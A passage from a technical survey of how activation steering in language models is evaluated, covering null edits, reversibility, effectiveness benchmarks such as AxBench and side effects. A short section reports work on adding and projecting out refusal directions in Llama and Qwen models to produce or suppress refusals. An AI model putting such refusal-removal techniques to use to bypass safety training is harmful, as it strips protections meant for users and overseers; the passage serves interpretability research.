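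Gates could in principle pass the null-edit test by falling to zero when a reply already has the attribute. But Gurgurov and colleagues trained the single-attribute gates with a penalty for moving away from a fixed positive strength, because gates otherwise tended to shrink towards zero. The penalty applies even when the text needs no steering. Removing it lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.6 to 81.9.

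Some of the steering targets come close to a null edit, since instruction-tuned models are already mostly serious and non-toxic. Constant steering towards these two targets scored 96.5 and 99.0, so the attribute stayed in place. Composition also requires the rest of the reply to stay the same, which these scores do not measure. The questions were split equally among the nine languages, so one in nine was already in the target language and would probably have been answered in it without steering. Because the model always chose its most probable token, comparing those answers with and without steering would test composition directly.

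## Reversibility: does undoing the edit restore the original?

An experimenter can undo a steering edit at the layer where they made it, at a later layer, or after the model has finished writing. This choice affects what they can conclude if undoing the edit restores the original.

### Three places to undo an edit

Adding αv to an activation and then subtracting it at the same place restores the activation, because h + αv − αv = h. This works for any vector, as does a null edit at strength zero, so it doesn't show what v represents. Clamping is nearly as easy to undo, although in the worked example the experimenter found a remainder when measuring the feature again. Projection loses information because it gives different activations the same value along the deleted direction, so restoring the original requires a record of the deleted amount.

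Subtracting the vector at a later layer tests whether the layers in between have already computed something new from it. If they have only passed it along, the subtraction removes its effect; otherwise, part of the effect survives. In all 14 cases that Shih and colleagues tested, part of the effect survived only late in the network.

The most demanding option is to let the steered model finish its text, then steer back starting from that text alone. This most closely matches the test for images, where the second edit receives only the edited image. Rerunning the prompt with steering off can't replace this test, because the model keeps nothing from the steered run and will always reproduce the original text under greedy decoding or with saved noise.

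No published study seems to have steered finished texts back in this way. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested similar round trips with written instructions instead of steering. They asked 19 models to transform real work documents and then, in a new session, to reverse the change. One task was to split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merge them in date order. The three best models, which were among the strongest available in early 2026, recovered 94% to 97% of the content after one round trip and 71.5% to 81% after ten.

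Recovery after one round trip poorly predicted recovery after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both recovered about 91% after the first, but 48% and 64% after the tenth. A model that ignored both instructions would score 100%, as the identity function would for images, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models attempted the edits. They also chose only edits that can be reversed in principle. Merging the files restores the ledger because splitting it discards no information, whereas changing a text's tone or topic may discard a lot.

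### Why correct steering can fail the test

Reversibility is strictly required only if each observation could have come from just one value of the noise. Sampled text violates this condition at every word. In the earlier example, where steering swaps the logits of "he" (2.0) and "she" (1.5), a steered "she" could have been either word before steering, and someone who sees only the steered word can't tell which.

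Suppose the experimenter infers the noise afresh from the steered word, with the hindsight sampling of Ravfogel and colleagues, and then removes the steering. Both steps are carried out perfectly here:

| Original word | Steered word | Share of all cases | Original restored with saved noise | Original restored with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| he | she | 24% | 100% | 39% |
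| she | she | 38% | 100% | 61% |

Steering a text and then undoing the edit with fresh noise restores 70% of words. At that rate, a run of 25 words would return intact about once in 7,000 attempts. The process also changes some words that steering had left alone, and an original "she" comes back as "he" in 39% of cases. The overall proportion of "he" still returns to 62%, its level before steering.

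Null edits do not have this problem because they leave the logits unchanged. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) confirms this for step-by-step decisions under the same Gumbel rule. The many noise values that fit an observation can produce different outputs only when the logits change.

The same difficulty arises in image models with categorical attributes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use the Gumbel rule for these and call the result "(approximately) invertible" because they have to sample the noise. Monteiro and colleagues allow for several possible counterfactuals by treating the counterfactual function as random. For their autoencoders, they drew one function per image and reused it for repeated edits. Fixing the draw makes a result repeatable but can't recover information that the edited observation no longer contains.

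### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would compare the recovery rate with the best rate that a correct procedure could reach, which is 70% in the example. The worst case is 53%, the rate at which two independent unsteered words agree. An experimenter with the logits can calculate both rates without generating text. With more than two possible words, the best rate also depends on the rule that links noise to words, and *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) points out that data alone cannot show that the Gumbel rule is the correct one.

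An experimenter can make a mistake in steering back and still get nearly the same recovery rate. The 70% rate comes from inferring the noise with the steered logits. If the experimenter instead treats the steered text as ordinary text, they infer the noise with the unsteered logits and then subtract the vector, which moves the logits to 2.5 and 1.0. This restores 69% of the original words, but "he" now makes up 70% of the text instead of 62%, so steering back has overshot. A test should therefore check the overall frequencies as well as the individual words.

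A weaker test checks only whether the attribute returns, for example whether a text that steering made formal becomes informal again. This doesn't require an invertible process, but it amounts to testing effectiveness twice. The attribute can also return while the edit remains in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into a model's weights and then trained the model further. In some runs the original behaviour came back although the change to the weights persisted. The attribute's return should count as reversal only with evidence that the rest of the text is closer to the original than a fresh sample would be.

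### Layers that correct activations

Sampling loses information, and the model's layers may too. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs that layers pull unusual activations towards more typical ones. They studied OLMo 3, Qwen 3 and two Llama models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They rotated an activation without changing its length, passed it through one or more layers, and measured how far the output moved for each degree of rotation.

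The output moved slowly around activations from real text, so the layers keep nearby points there relatively close together, but it moved fast between two real activations. Finlayson and colleagues call the slow regions basins and the fast zones between them barriers. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared a single basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a ROC AUC between 0.938 and 0.996.

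The evidence for correction comes from the length of the activations. Real activations generally grow from layer to layer, whereas artificial ones shrank at many layers. After passing through more layers, they began to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had moved them into more natural regions. But activations would grow this way in any natural region, so the growth does not show that a steered activation returns to where it started.

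Steering can carry an activation across a barrier. In layers 16 to 19 of Llama, English, Chinese and Greek text each had a basin of its own. When the researchers rotated English activations towards Chinese, the model's most probable next token was English in the first basin and Chinese in the second. They then tried setting the steering strength separately for each activation, so that it landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. These are the results for 10,000 tokens of web text from outside Wikipedia, the source of the steering vectors:

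| Steering strength | Next token is Chinese | Next token is in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two averages | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Constant, tuned on examples | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set for each activation to reach the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each activation | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Aiming for the basin beat a tuned constant strength by only about three percentage points, which is modest evidence that the basins matter for steering. The test covered only steering from English to Chinese. English had the largest basin, so a step that is long enough in one direction may be too short in the other.

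A simple model shows how correction would affect a round trip. Suppose an activation is a single number, and each layer moves it halfway towards 0 or 10, whichever is closer. The experimenter starts at 1, adds some amount, lets three layers run, subtracts the same amount, and lets three more layers run.

| Amount added | Just after adding | Three layers later | Just after subtracting | Three layers later |
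|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.375 | −1.625 | −0.203 |
| 4.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 9.625 | 3.625 | 0.453 |

Adding 2 does not move the activation across the boundary at 5. The layers remove most of the edit, so subtracting the full 2 overshoots. Adding 4.2 just crosses the boundary, but the layers then pull the activation so close to 10 that subtracting 4.2 does not bring it back across. After adding 6, subtracting 6 returns the activation to the original side of the boundary, though not to its exact value in the unedited run.

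The layers also shrink differences between starting points. If the experimenter adds 6 to activations of 1 and 2, three layers later the values are 9.625 and 9.75, only 0.125 apart. Recovering the original difference means multiplying this gap by eight, which also multiplies any rounding error or other disturbance. Undoing the edit could therefore restore the language of a text more easily than its exact wording.

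Real layers may lose less than this. The study measured how strongly layers compress a region relative to its surroundings, so distances inside a basin need not shrink in absolute terms. Many of its experiments also removed the preceding text, so attention could not bring back information from earlier tokens. In normal use, the earlier text can also keep a change in place. When the researchers steered only the first token of a reply towards refusal, the model declined a harmless question, and the activations at later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin without further steering.

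Related work suggests that models can cancel weak edits almost completely. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six models and measured the effect near the final layer. The rotations had little effect until they reached a threshold. Rotations toward directions for concepts such as gender and wealth reached it slightly sooner than rotations toward mixtures of two such directions. For two equally sensitive directions, the results imply that the rotation toward an even mixture has to be about 5% larger. A weakly steered model may therefore pass a reversibility test because the edit had almost no effect.

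### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding a direction may produce a behaviour even if removing the direction does not stop it. The sign of the edit also matters. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, steered models along the output directions of single neurons. Pushing an activation one way could change the behaviour, while pushing it the other way could make the text collapse without changing the behaviour first.

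Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared adding and removing steering directions for two kinds of refusal in a Llama and a Qwen model. For refusals that come from safety training, adding a single direction produced refusals and projecting it out suppressed them. Removal worked less well on refusals in general, such as those of a model told to decline every request. In Llama, even removing five directions did not reliably stop these refusals. In Qwen, removal had some effect but made the replies less coherent.

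The asymmetry may arise because several mechanisms can each make the model refuse. Activating one would then be enough to cause a refusal, but preventing refusal would require disabling all of them. The set-up could also explain part of the asymmetry, because Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for adding directions but removed them from a default range of layers.

They added directions on some prompts and removed them on others, so their comparison is not a round trip. But it shows a weakness in tests that only undo the experimenter's own edits. Subtracting a vector just after adding it works perfectly, even if subtracting the same vector cannot remove a behaviour that the model produced on its own. A reversibility test should therefore also start from texts that already have the attribute, remove it, and try to restore it.

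## Effectiveness: does the intended attribute take the intended value?

A steering edit is effective if the attribute has the requested value afterwards. To test this on text, an experimenter needs a pseudo-oracle to measure the attribute, a requested value to compare the measurement with, and results for individual prompts as well as averages. Many steering experiments include only the pseudo-oracle.

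### Reading an attribute from text

A program can measure some attributes directly. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), for example, models played a lottery game, and the attribute was the amount of play money at which they switched between a safe and a risky choice. Tone and topic usually need a judge, which is now most often another language model.

A judge agrees better with people when the attribute is defined more precisely. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared a judge's scores with human scores on 432 texts and found a rank correlation of 0.96 for the most narrowly defined concepts and 0.81 for the broadest. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that *AxBench* checked its judge against five people, who each scored 30 steered texts. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, so it agreed with the people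 about as well as they agreed with each other (0.57). However, a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other.

Such errors partly cancel out in averages but matter a lot for a single text, so a counterfactual, which concerns one text, needs a more reliable measurement than a comparison of methods does. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tried three wordings of the same judging instruction on 50 pairs of replies. The judge preferred the improved steering method in 20, 24 and 33 pairs, so the winner depended on the wording. Any two wordings gave the same verdict on only 46% to 60% of the pairs.

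### Why the reading must be independent of the edit

A probe computes a reading of an attribute from an activation h as w·h + b, and people often steer along the same direction w. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculates how far each activation has to move along w for the reading to reach its target. If the reading is −3, the target is 1 and w has length 2, the steering strength is (1 − (−3)) / 2 = 2. As with the earlier edit that moves an activation to a chosen position along an axis, the reading reaches its target whatever the direction represents, so the probe used to set the strength can't also show that the edit changed the attribute.

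A direction that detects an attribute well can be poor at changing it. In *AxBench*, linear probes detected concepts with an average ROC AUC of 0.940, almost the best result, but scored only 0.098 out of 2 as steering vectors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers correct, including using the weights of a probe for correctness. The edits changed the outputs but did not consistently improve success on new questions. One edit was trained to increase a reward, and the reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks the edit did no better than a random direction of the same size. These tests were small, but like the X-ray models that were graded by their own training signal, they show that a measure used to build an edit can improve without the attribute changing as intended.

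### Turning a strength into a value

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes how steering strength is currently chosen as "ad hoc tuning". In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead calibrated strength against behaviour. They set target average scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for traits such as sycophancy and humour in three models, with GPT-4.1-mini rating the replies from 0 to 100. For each trait, they measured the average score at several strengths on ten questions, fitted a rising curve, and chose the smallest strength at which the curve reached the target. They then tested that strength on ten new questions, with ten replies to each. For sycophancy in a Qwen model, the average scores for the four targets were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

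Across seven traits, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, depending on the model. These averages cover only the requests that fell within the range of the fitted curves, which were 22, 20 and 14 of the 28 requests for the three models. In the third model, the other 14 requested values were out of reach at every tested strength.

These requests also concern averages. An average of 60 could come from replies that all score about 60, or from equal numbers of replies scoring 20 and 100. In the second case, the calibration is perfect even though no reply has the requested value.

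Doubling the steering strength rarely doubles the effect, so calibration requires measuring the effect at many strengths. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies with three small models, 150 concepts and 50 prompts. GPT-5-nano labelled each reply as understeered (the concept was missing), successful, or oversteered (the reply no longer made sense as an answer). As strength rose, the share of successes first rose and then fell. The best range varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts, so a strength calibrated for one concept may not work for another. Across all strengths tested, only 11% to 23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector.

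Fan and colleagues left out every combination of prompt and concept where the unsteered reply already showed the concept. This keeps them from crediting the edit with something the model would have done anyway, but it also removes the cases that would have tested composition.

### Averages that hide failures

Suppose steering is meant to raise a score, and the score changes by +8, +8, −2 and −2 on four prompts. The average change is +3, although the score fell on half of the prompts. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls such inputs anti-steerable and found that they made up almost half of the inputs in many datasets.

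*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested whether better-worded training prompts would help. The measure was the difference between the logits of the desired and undesired answers. Vectors from seven kinds of prompt had similar average effects, but steering still reduced this difference for between 29% and 43% of the test samples. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. These reductions did not necessarily change the model's answer. If the difference falls from 3.0 to 2.8, for example, the model still gives the desired answer.

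Part of the variation came from how the question presented the desired answer, not from the attribute. The 2024 study used multiple-choice questions, and the effect of steering depended, for instance, on the answer's position among the options. The vectors had this bias even though the training examples were balanced across positions.

Experimenters can avoid hiding these failures by reporting how many individual cases change. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied whether a model decides to use a tool. Among examples where the unsteered model used no tool, it counted how many switched to using one under steering, then did the reverse for examples where the model had used a tool. This flip rate compares each steered output with the unsteered output on the same input, which is the comparison a counterfactual requires.

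### AxBench and the case against sparse autoencoders

*AxBench*, published in January 2025, was the first large comparison of steering methods on free-form text. Its 500 concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, the researchers steered two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) at two layers each while the models answered ten everyday instructions. They tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept, and reported the score on the other five.

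A judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 for any of them makes the overall score 0. In the prompting baseline, another model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request.

Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, which learned to detect and produce a concept at the same time, reached 0.543. Vectors made from differences of averages scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. Replacing each SAE feature with the one that best detected the concept in labelled text lowered the SAE score to 0.157.

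A low score in this test can mean that the direction has little effect or that its description is wrong. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that people had been choosing the wrong features. Descriptions usually come from the texts that activate a feature, but a feature that responds to a word may not make the model write it. One feature they studied responded strongly to the word "primary", but steering with it either had no effect or made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

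They therefore scored features by their effect on the output. They used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. Then they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether one of those tokens became probable. The output score rises with the token's probability and rank, and computing it takes only one pass through the model per feature.

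Their first test of the method was not independent. It counted how often the steered text contained the tokens that the direction itself promotes, and the output score uses the same list. Their second test used *AxBench*'s judge and is more convincing. These are the results for the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |
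| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features | *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, roughly the difference between the third row and the last. But their rerun without selection also beat the original figures, perhaps because they drew different instructions or the judge was unstable. Compared with that rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The last row also covers only the features that passed the filter, whereas the baselines cover every concept. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that a test that needs little compute can find them, but not that SAEs can steer towards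 any concept a user might name.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the descriptions as well. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They kept up to 50 feature-tag pairs per site and required a minimum output score. They then chose each feature's clamping value by repeated cross-validation on 20 instructions.

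On several sites, the selected features scored about as well as the LoRA baseline but below prompting. However, the LoRA score came from *AxBench* and was measured on that paper's concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the original descriptions, which suggests that the topics were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Stronger evidence for the features is that they mostly closed the gap with prompting on the score for containing the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also found replies that clearly matched the topic but got no points for it, so the judge may have understated some effects.

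### Replacing the vector with a trained network

In the same month, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, reported the first learned steering method that consistently beat prompting on the benchmark. Instead of adding one fixed vector, they trained a network v that takes an activation and a written description c of the concept, and returns a direction in which to move the activation. The edit has three steps:

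hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/3) · v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

T is the strength and tₖ marks progress through the steps. After each step, the network computes a new direction from the updated activation, so the path can curve and can differ from token to token. If v always returned the same direction, the three steps would add Tv in total, which is ordinary steering.

They trained the network on about 16,000 concepts, using replies that express each concept as targets. They then tested it on concepts and instructions not seen in training, always at a strength of 2. On the smaller Gemma model it scored 1.015, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With one step instead of three it scored 0.837, so most of its lead came from recomputing the direction. On the larger model it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091 for prompting. The 0.022 difference is small, given that the 95% confidence interval on the smaller model was about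 ±0.05.

The judge may also have favoured the method, because GPT-4o-mini wrote *AxBench*'s training examples and scored the steered replies. A network trained on those examples could learn GPT-4o-mini's way of expressing a concept and get higher scores as a result. *MetaSteer* (2026) raises the general concern that steering research often uses the same model to generate and judge text.

### What the benchmark measures

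*AxBench* calls a steered reply the model's "counterfactual generation". Its scores measure effectiveness only in a weak sense, because the judge checks whether the concept is present and no particular value is requested. Like the coherence score of Bhalla and colleagues, the scores also don't depend on what the model would have written without steering.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) came closer to the causal question by asking people and judges whether a steered output showed a reasoning strategy more clearly than the unsteered output for the same problem. The judges agreed with people on 82% of 200 pairs.

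The relevance and fluency scores measure the quality of the reply, which sometimes conflicts with effectiveness. For example, steering towards punctuation marks may fill a reply with them, which fulfils the request but ruins the fluency. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left such concepts out of its human study on the grounds that success there is "indistinguishable from degraded generation". The relevance score seems to be the least reliable. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), people scored 1,200 texts using the judge's instructions. The judge agreed with them reasonably well on concepts and fluency, but in 176 cases it rated the text as strongly related to the instruction when people rated it as weakly related.

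A method whose concept score stays near zero at every strength is also ineffective in the causal sense, so low scores on the benchmark can be used to rule out methods. A high score is good evidence of control, but it can't show that a vector changed the variable it is named after, because prompting also scores well even though no one sets an internal variable.

### A vector that learned an answer label

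*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, August 2026) describes a vector that seemed to repair a model's reasoning but mainly changed its preferred answer. Yuan and Vlachos gave a small Llama model statements such as "Alice is married to Bob" and asked whether a second statement followed from the first (entailment) or contradicted it. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly all the entailment items right and all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice", wrong.

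They made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on items the model got wrong from the average on items it got right. When they applied it only to the kinds of item that contain contradictions, accuracy on those items rose to 100%, and accuracy elsewhere did not fall. But the items the model got right were almost all entailments and the ones it got wrong were almost all contradictions, so the vector separated the two answers at least as well as it separated good reasoning from bad. A model that always answers "contradiction" would also score 100% on a set that contains only contradictions.

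Their main test applied the vector to 500 entailment items, on which the unsteered model scored 99.6%. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were false contradictions. Better reasoning would have left these answers unchanged, so if the stated target is correct reasoning, these are failed null edits as well. The test is easy to run because it needs only the model's answers, and it detects the fault because the new items use the same answer labels. Checks on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, would have missed the fault because those answers don't involve either label.

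Further tests pointed to the same explanation:

- They skipped the activations and added a constant to the logit of the answer label, choosing its size to match the vector's effect on the logits. Accuracy was identical to steering on three other reasoning tests, though each used only 100 items.
- The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Steering only at the final answer token gave the full improvement, and steering only during the reasoning gave none.
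- They shuffled which items counted as right and wrong before computing the vector. The new vector also scored 100% on a set of contradictions, whereas random vectors of the same length had no effect.
- They translated the vector into the activation space of a Qwen model with a learned linear map. It raised accuracy there from 6.2% to 96.6%.

The test by token position is the most direct, since a vector that improved reasoning should work while the model is reasoning. The transfer to Qwen is weaker evidence, because two models might also share a direction for real reasoning. Shuffling gives both groups the same mix of items on average, so the result for the shuffled vector is puzzling. A possible explanation is that small chance differences between the groups remain along the direction in which activations vary most, which here separates the answers, and that scaling the vector to a fixed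 length magnifies them.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the contradictions without destroying correct entailment answers, which is inconsistent with their results by strength. Those results show 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used. If those figures are right, a weaker edit might have passed the main test.

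The risk extends beyond answer labels. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares each framework's steering vector with a rival framework's vector on the same score. Each vector should raise the score for its own framework more than the rival vector does, but the vectors were interchangeable. A vector can therefore affect moral reasoning without representing the framework it is named after.

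### Predicting when steering will work

The contrasting examples may help predict how effective steering will be. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering had larger effects and moved fewer samples in the wrong direction when these examples differed in a consistent direction and their activations were well separated.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this in September 2026 to six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

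(squared length of the steering vector) / (variance within set A + variance within set B)

If the squared length is 9 and the variances, summed over all dimensions, are 2 and 4, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, defined as the slope of the line relating strength to the model's average preference for the desired answer. A further test used artificial activations with a known true direction to find out why. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. Noisy examples therefore seem to make steering fail because the computed vector doesn't closely match the true direction.

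The ratio predicts only an average, and the evidence is a correlation from multiple-choice questions. A single slope can also be misleading, because *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that responses to strength were not linear. A high ratio also doesn't identify which attribute separates the two sets. If activations differ sharply between entailment and contradiction items, a vector like the one Yuan and Vlachos examined would have a high ratio even though its label is wrong.

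Khan and colleagues linked the steering strength an SAE feature needs to how crowded the decoder directions are around it. The rank correlation was −0.546 in the larger of two Gemma models, −0.288 at the same layer of the smaller one, and weaker still in Llama. An experimenter could use crowding to partly rank features in advance, but hardly to predict the strength itself.

Fan and colleagues predict the outcome for individual replies, which is closer to what a counterfactual requires. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, then run the unsteered model over the same text, so any difference between the activations comes from the edit. A classifier uses these differences to predict whether the full reply will be understeered, successful or oversteered. Its F1 score on new concepts, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.7. An experimenter could use it to abandon a poor steering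 strength early. But because the classifier was trained on the judge's labels, it predicts whether a reply will contain the concept and make sense, not whether the concept is the only thing that changed.

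## Unintended changes: do the other attributes stay the same?

A steering edit can set its target attribute to exactly the requested value and still produce a wrong counterfactual because it also changed another attribute. To find such changes, an experimenter has to measure attributes the edit was not meant to affect.

### Change one attribute, measure all of them

Image researchers record the results in a table with a row for each edited attribute and a column for each measured attribute. The diagonal shows effectiveness, and the other cells show off-target effects. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024), a separate predictor measures each attribute in the edited image. The benchmark also requires minimality, meaning the edited image should differ from the original only because of the edited attribute. An edit can succeed on its target and still change other attributes.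 *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) edited the volumes of brain regions. For four regions, all the models made larger errors on attributes that should have stayed the same than on the edited volume.

The same table works for text. The experimenter lists attributes, chooses a pseudo-oracle for each, and runs every prompt with and without the edit, using greedy decoding or fixed sampling noise. The invented example below shows one row of such a table, written as a column, for an edit meant to make 100 replies formal.

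| Attribute | Replies with it before | Replies with it after | Replies that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 85 | 65 |
| Longer than 100 words | 30 | 60 | 34 |
| Positive in tone | 50 | 50 | 24 |
| In English | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The edit works, but it also makes many replies longer. The number of positive replies stays at 50 because 12 replies become positive and 12 stop being positive. Comparing averages would miss these 24 changes, each of which is an error if the edit should not change tone. Some may instead be classifier errors. A classifier that mislabels 7% of texts at random would show about 13 tone changes in 100 pairs of differently worded texts, even if the tone never changed.

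*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds a large table of side effects, with 67 measured behaviours. It first finds how strongly each behaviour can be steered before the text degrades, then increases the strength within that range and records the slope of every other behaviour against steering strength. The prompts have to give each behaviour a chance to appear. For example, answers to arithmetic questions would not show whether steering made a model less sympathetic to grieving users.

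Each row shows what else an edit changes, and each column shows whether other edits change the same attribute just as much. Shih and colleagues made the column comparison for word tasks, using directions of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and four other directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.544, but three of the other directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Testing only the intended vector in Qwen would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to its direction.

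### Why a second attribute changes

Two attributes can change together because their steering directions overlap, because they were correlated in the data, or because one influences the other. In the first two cases, the extra change is a fault in the edit. In the third, it can be part of a correct counterfactual.

Overlap is the easiest to check, since it only requires the cosine similarity between the two directions. But steering along one direction can affect other attributes even when their directions hardly overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an agent along directions for five traits, including autonomy and persistence. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering one trait also changed others. This can happen when later layers combine separate parts of the activation. Suppose an activation is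 (2, 3) and a later layer adds the two numbers to get 5. Increasing either number by 4 changes the sum to 9, although the two edits are at right angles.

Correlated data can put a second attribute into the steering vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested this on ten concepts from *AxBench*, comparing training examples that had the natural mix of topics with a set of the same size in which about 90% came from one group of topics. With the skewed examples, a vector based on averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic, and its benchmark score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting out the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The paper's method, which does not need topic labels, reached 0.543. These scores measure how well steering worked, not how often the topic appeared in the replies, so the evidence for leakage comes mainly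 from the cosine similarity.

In the same way, the answer label got into the vector that Yuan and Vlachos examined. Computing the vector by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, did not help, and accuracy on entailment items still fell to 44.2%. They suggest balancing right and wrong answers within each label. Image editing has the same problem. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), biased pairs of example prompts produced an age edit that also changed people's apparent gender.

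Balanced examples cannot remove a correlation that the model learned in training. If most of the formal text in its training data was also long, later layers may lengthen a reply whenever they detect formality, even if the steering vector contains no information about length.

### When the second attribute should change

If steering changes a story's season from summer to winter, the characters should probably put on coats. A one-attribute edit would keep them in summer clothes, whereas an ordinary intervention on the season would also change the clothes that depend on it. The experimenter has to decide which kind of change steering is meant to produce before counting the coats as an error.

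In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) measured how much this choice matters for chest X-rays. They assumed that age causes pleural effusion and that both reduce lung volume. They compared three ways of setting the attributes for an edited image: keeping all the other attributes fixed, updating them by statistical association, and updating only those downstream of the edit in the causal graph.

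| Edit | What they measured | Others fixed | By association | By causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Error in age, which should not change | 3.5 years | 9.7 years | 3.8 years |
| Lung volume | Error in age, which should not change | 3.7 years | 10.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Lung volume | Wrong effusion status, which should not change | 32% | 56% | 31% |
| Age | Mismatch between effusion and the new age | 23.7 years | 8.3 years | 8.3 years |

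For the last row, they estimated a patient's age from the effusion visible in the edited image and compared it with the requested age. Keeping effusion fixed did badly here because, according to the graph, it should change. Updating by association did badly on the first three rows because it treats an effect as a cause, as if removing the fluid around the lungs made a patient younger. The error of 3.5 years in the first row may come mostly from the age predictor, because the error was also about three years when age itself was edited.

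The graph-based approach did well on all four rows compared with the others, but it still changed the effusion status in 31% of the lung edits, where it should stay the same according to the graph. The approach also depends on the graph being right. When Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately reversed the arrows in a similar experiment on coloured digits, it did as badly on each measurement as the worse of the other two.

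There is no agreed causal graph for the attributes of text, but a full table can hint at one, because influence often runs one way. Overlap between two steering vectors of equal length is symmetric, so it probably doesn't explain a case where steering the season changes the clothes but steering the clothes leaves the season alone. Bad examples could still explain it, since the vector for winter could contain coats while the vector for coats contains nothing about winter.

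### Four concepts with controlled correlations

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether correlated data explains the side effects of steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known attributes: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The grammar let them set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment. They trained several types of SAE on the activations of two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, for about 383,000 of these sentences.

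On unsteered text, each attribute was spread over many features, and a classifier usually needed at least ten of them to detect it well. But most features responded to at most one attribute, which suggested that steering one feature should change only one attribute.

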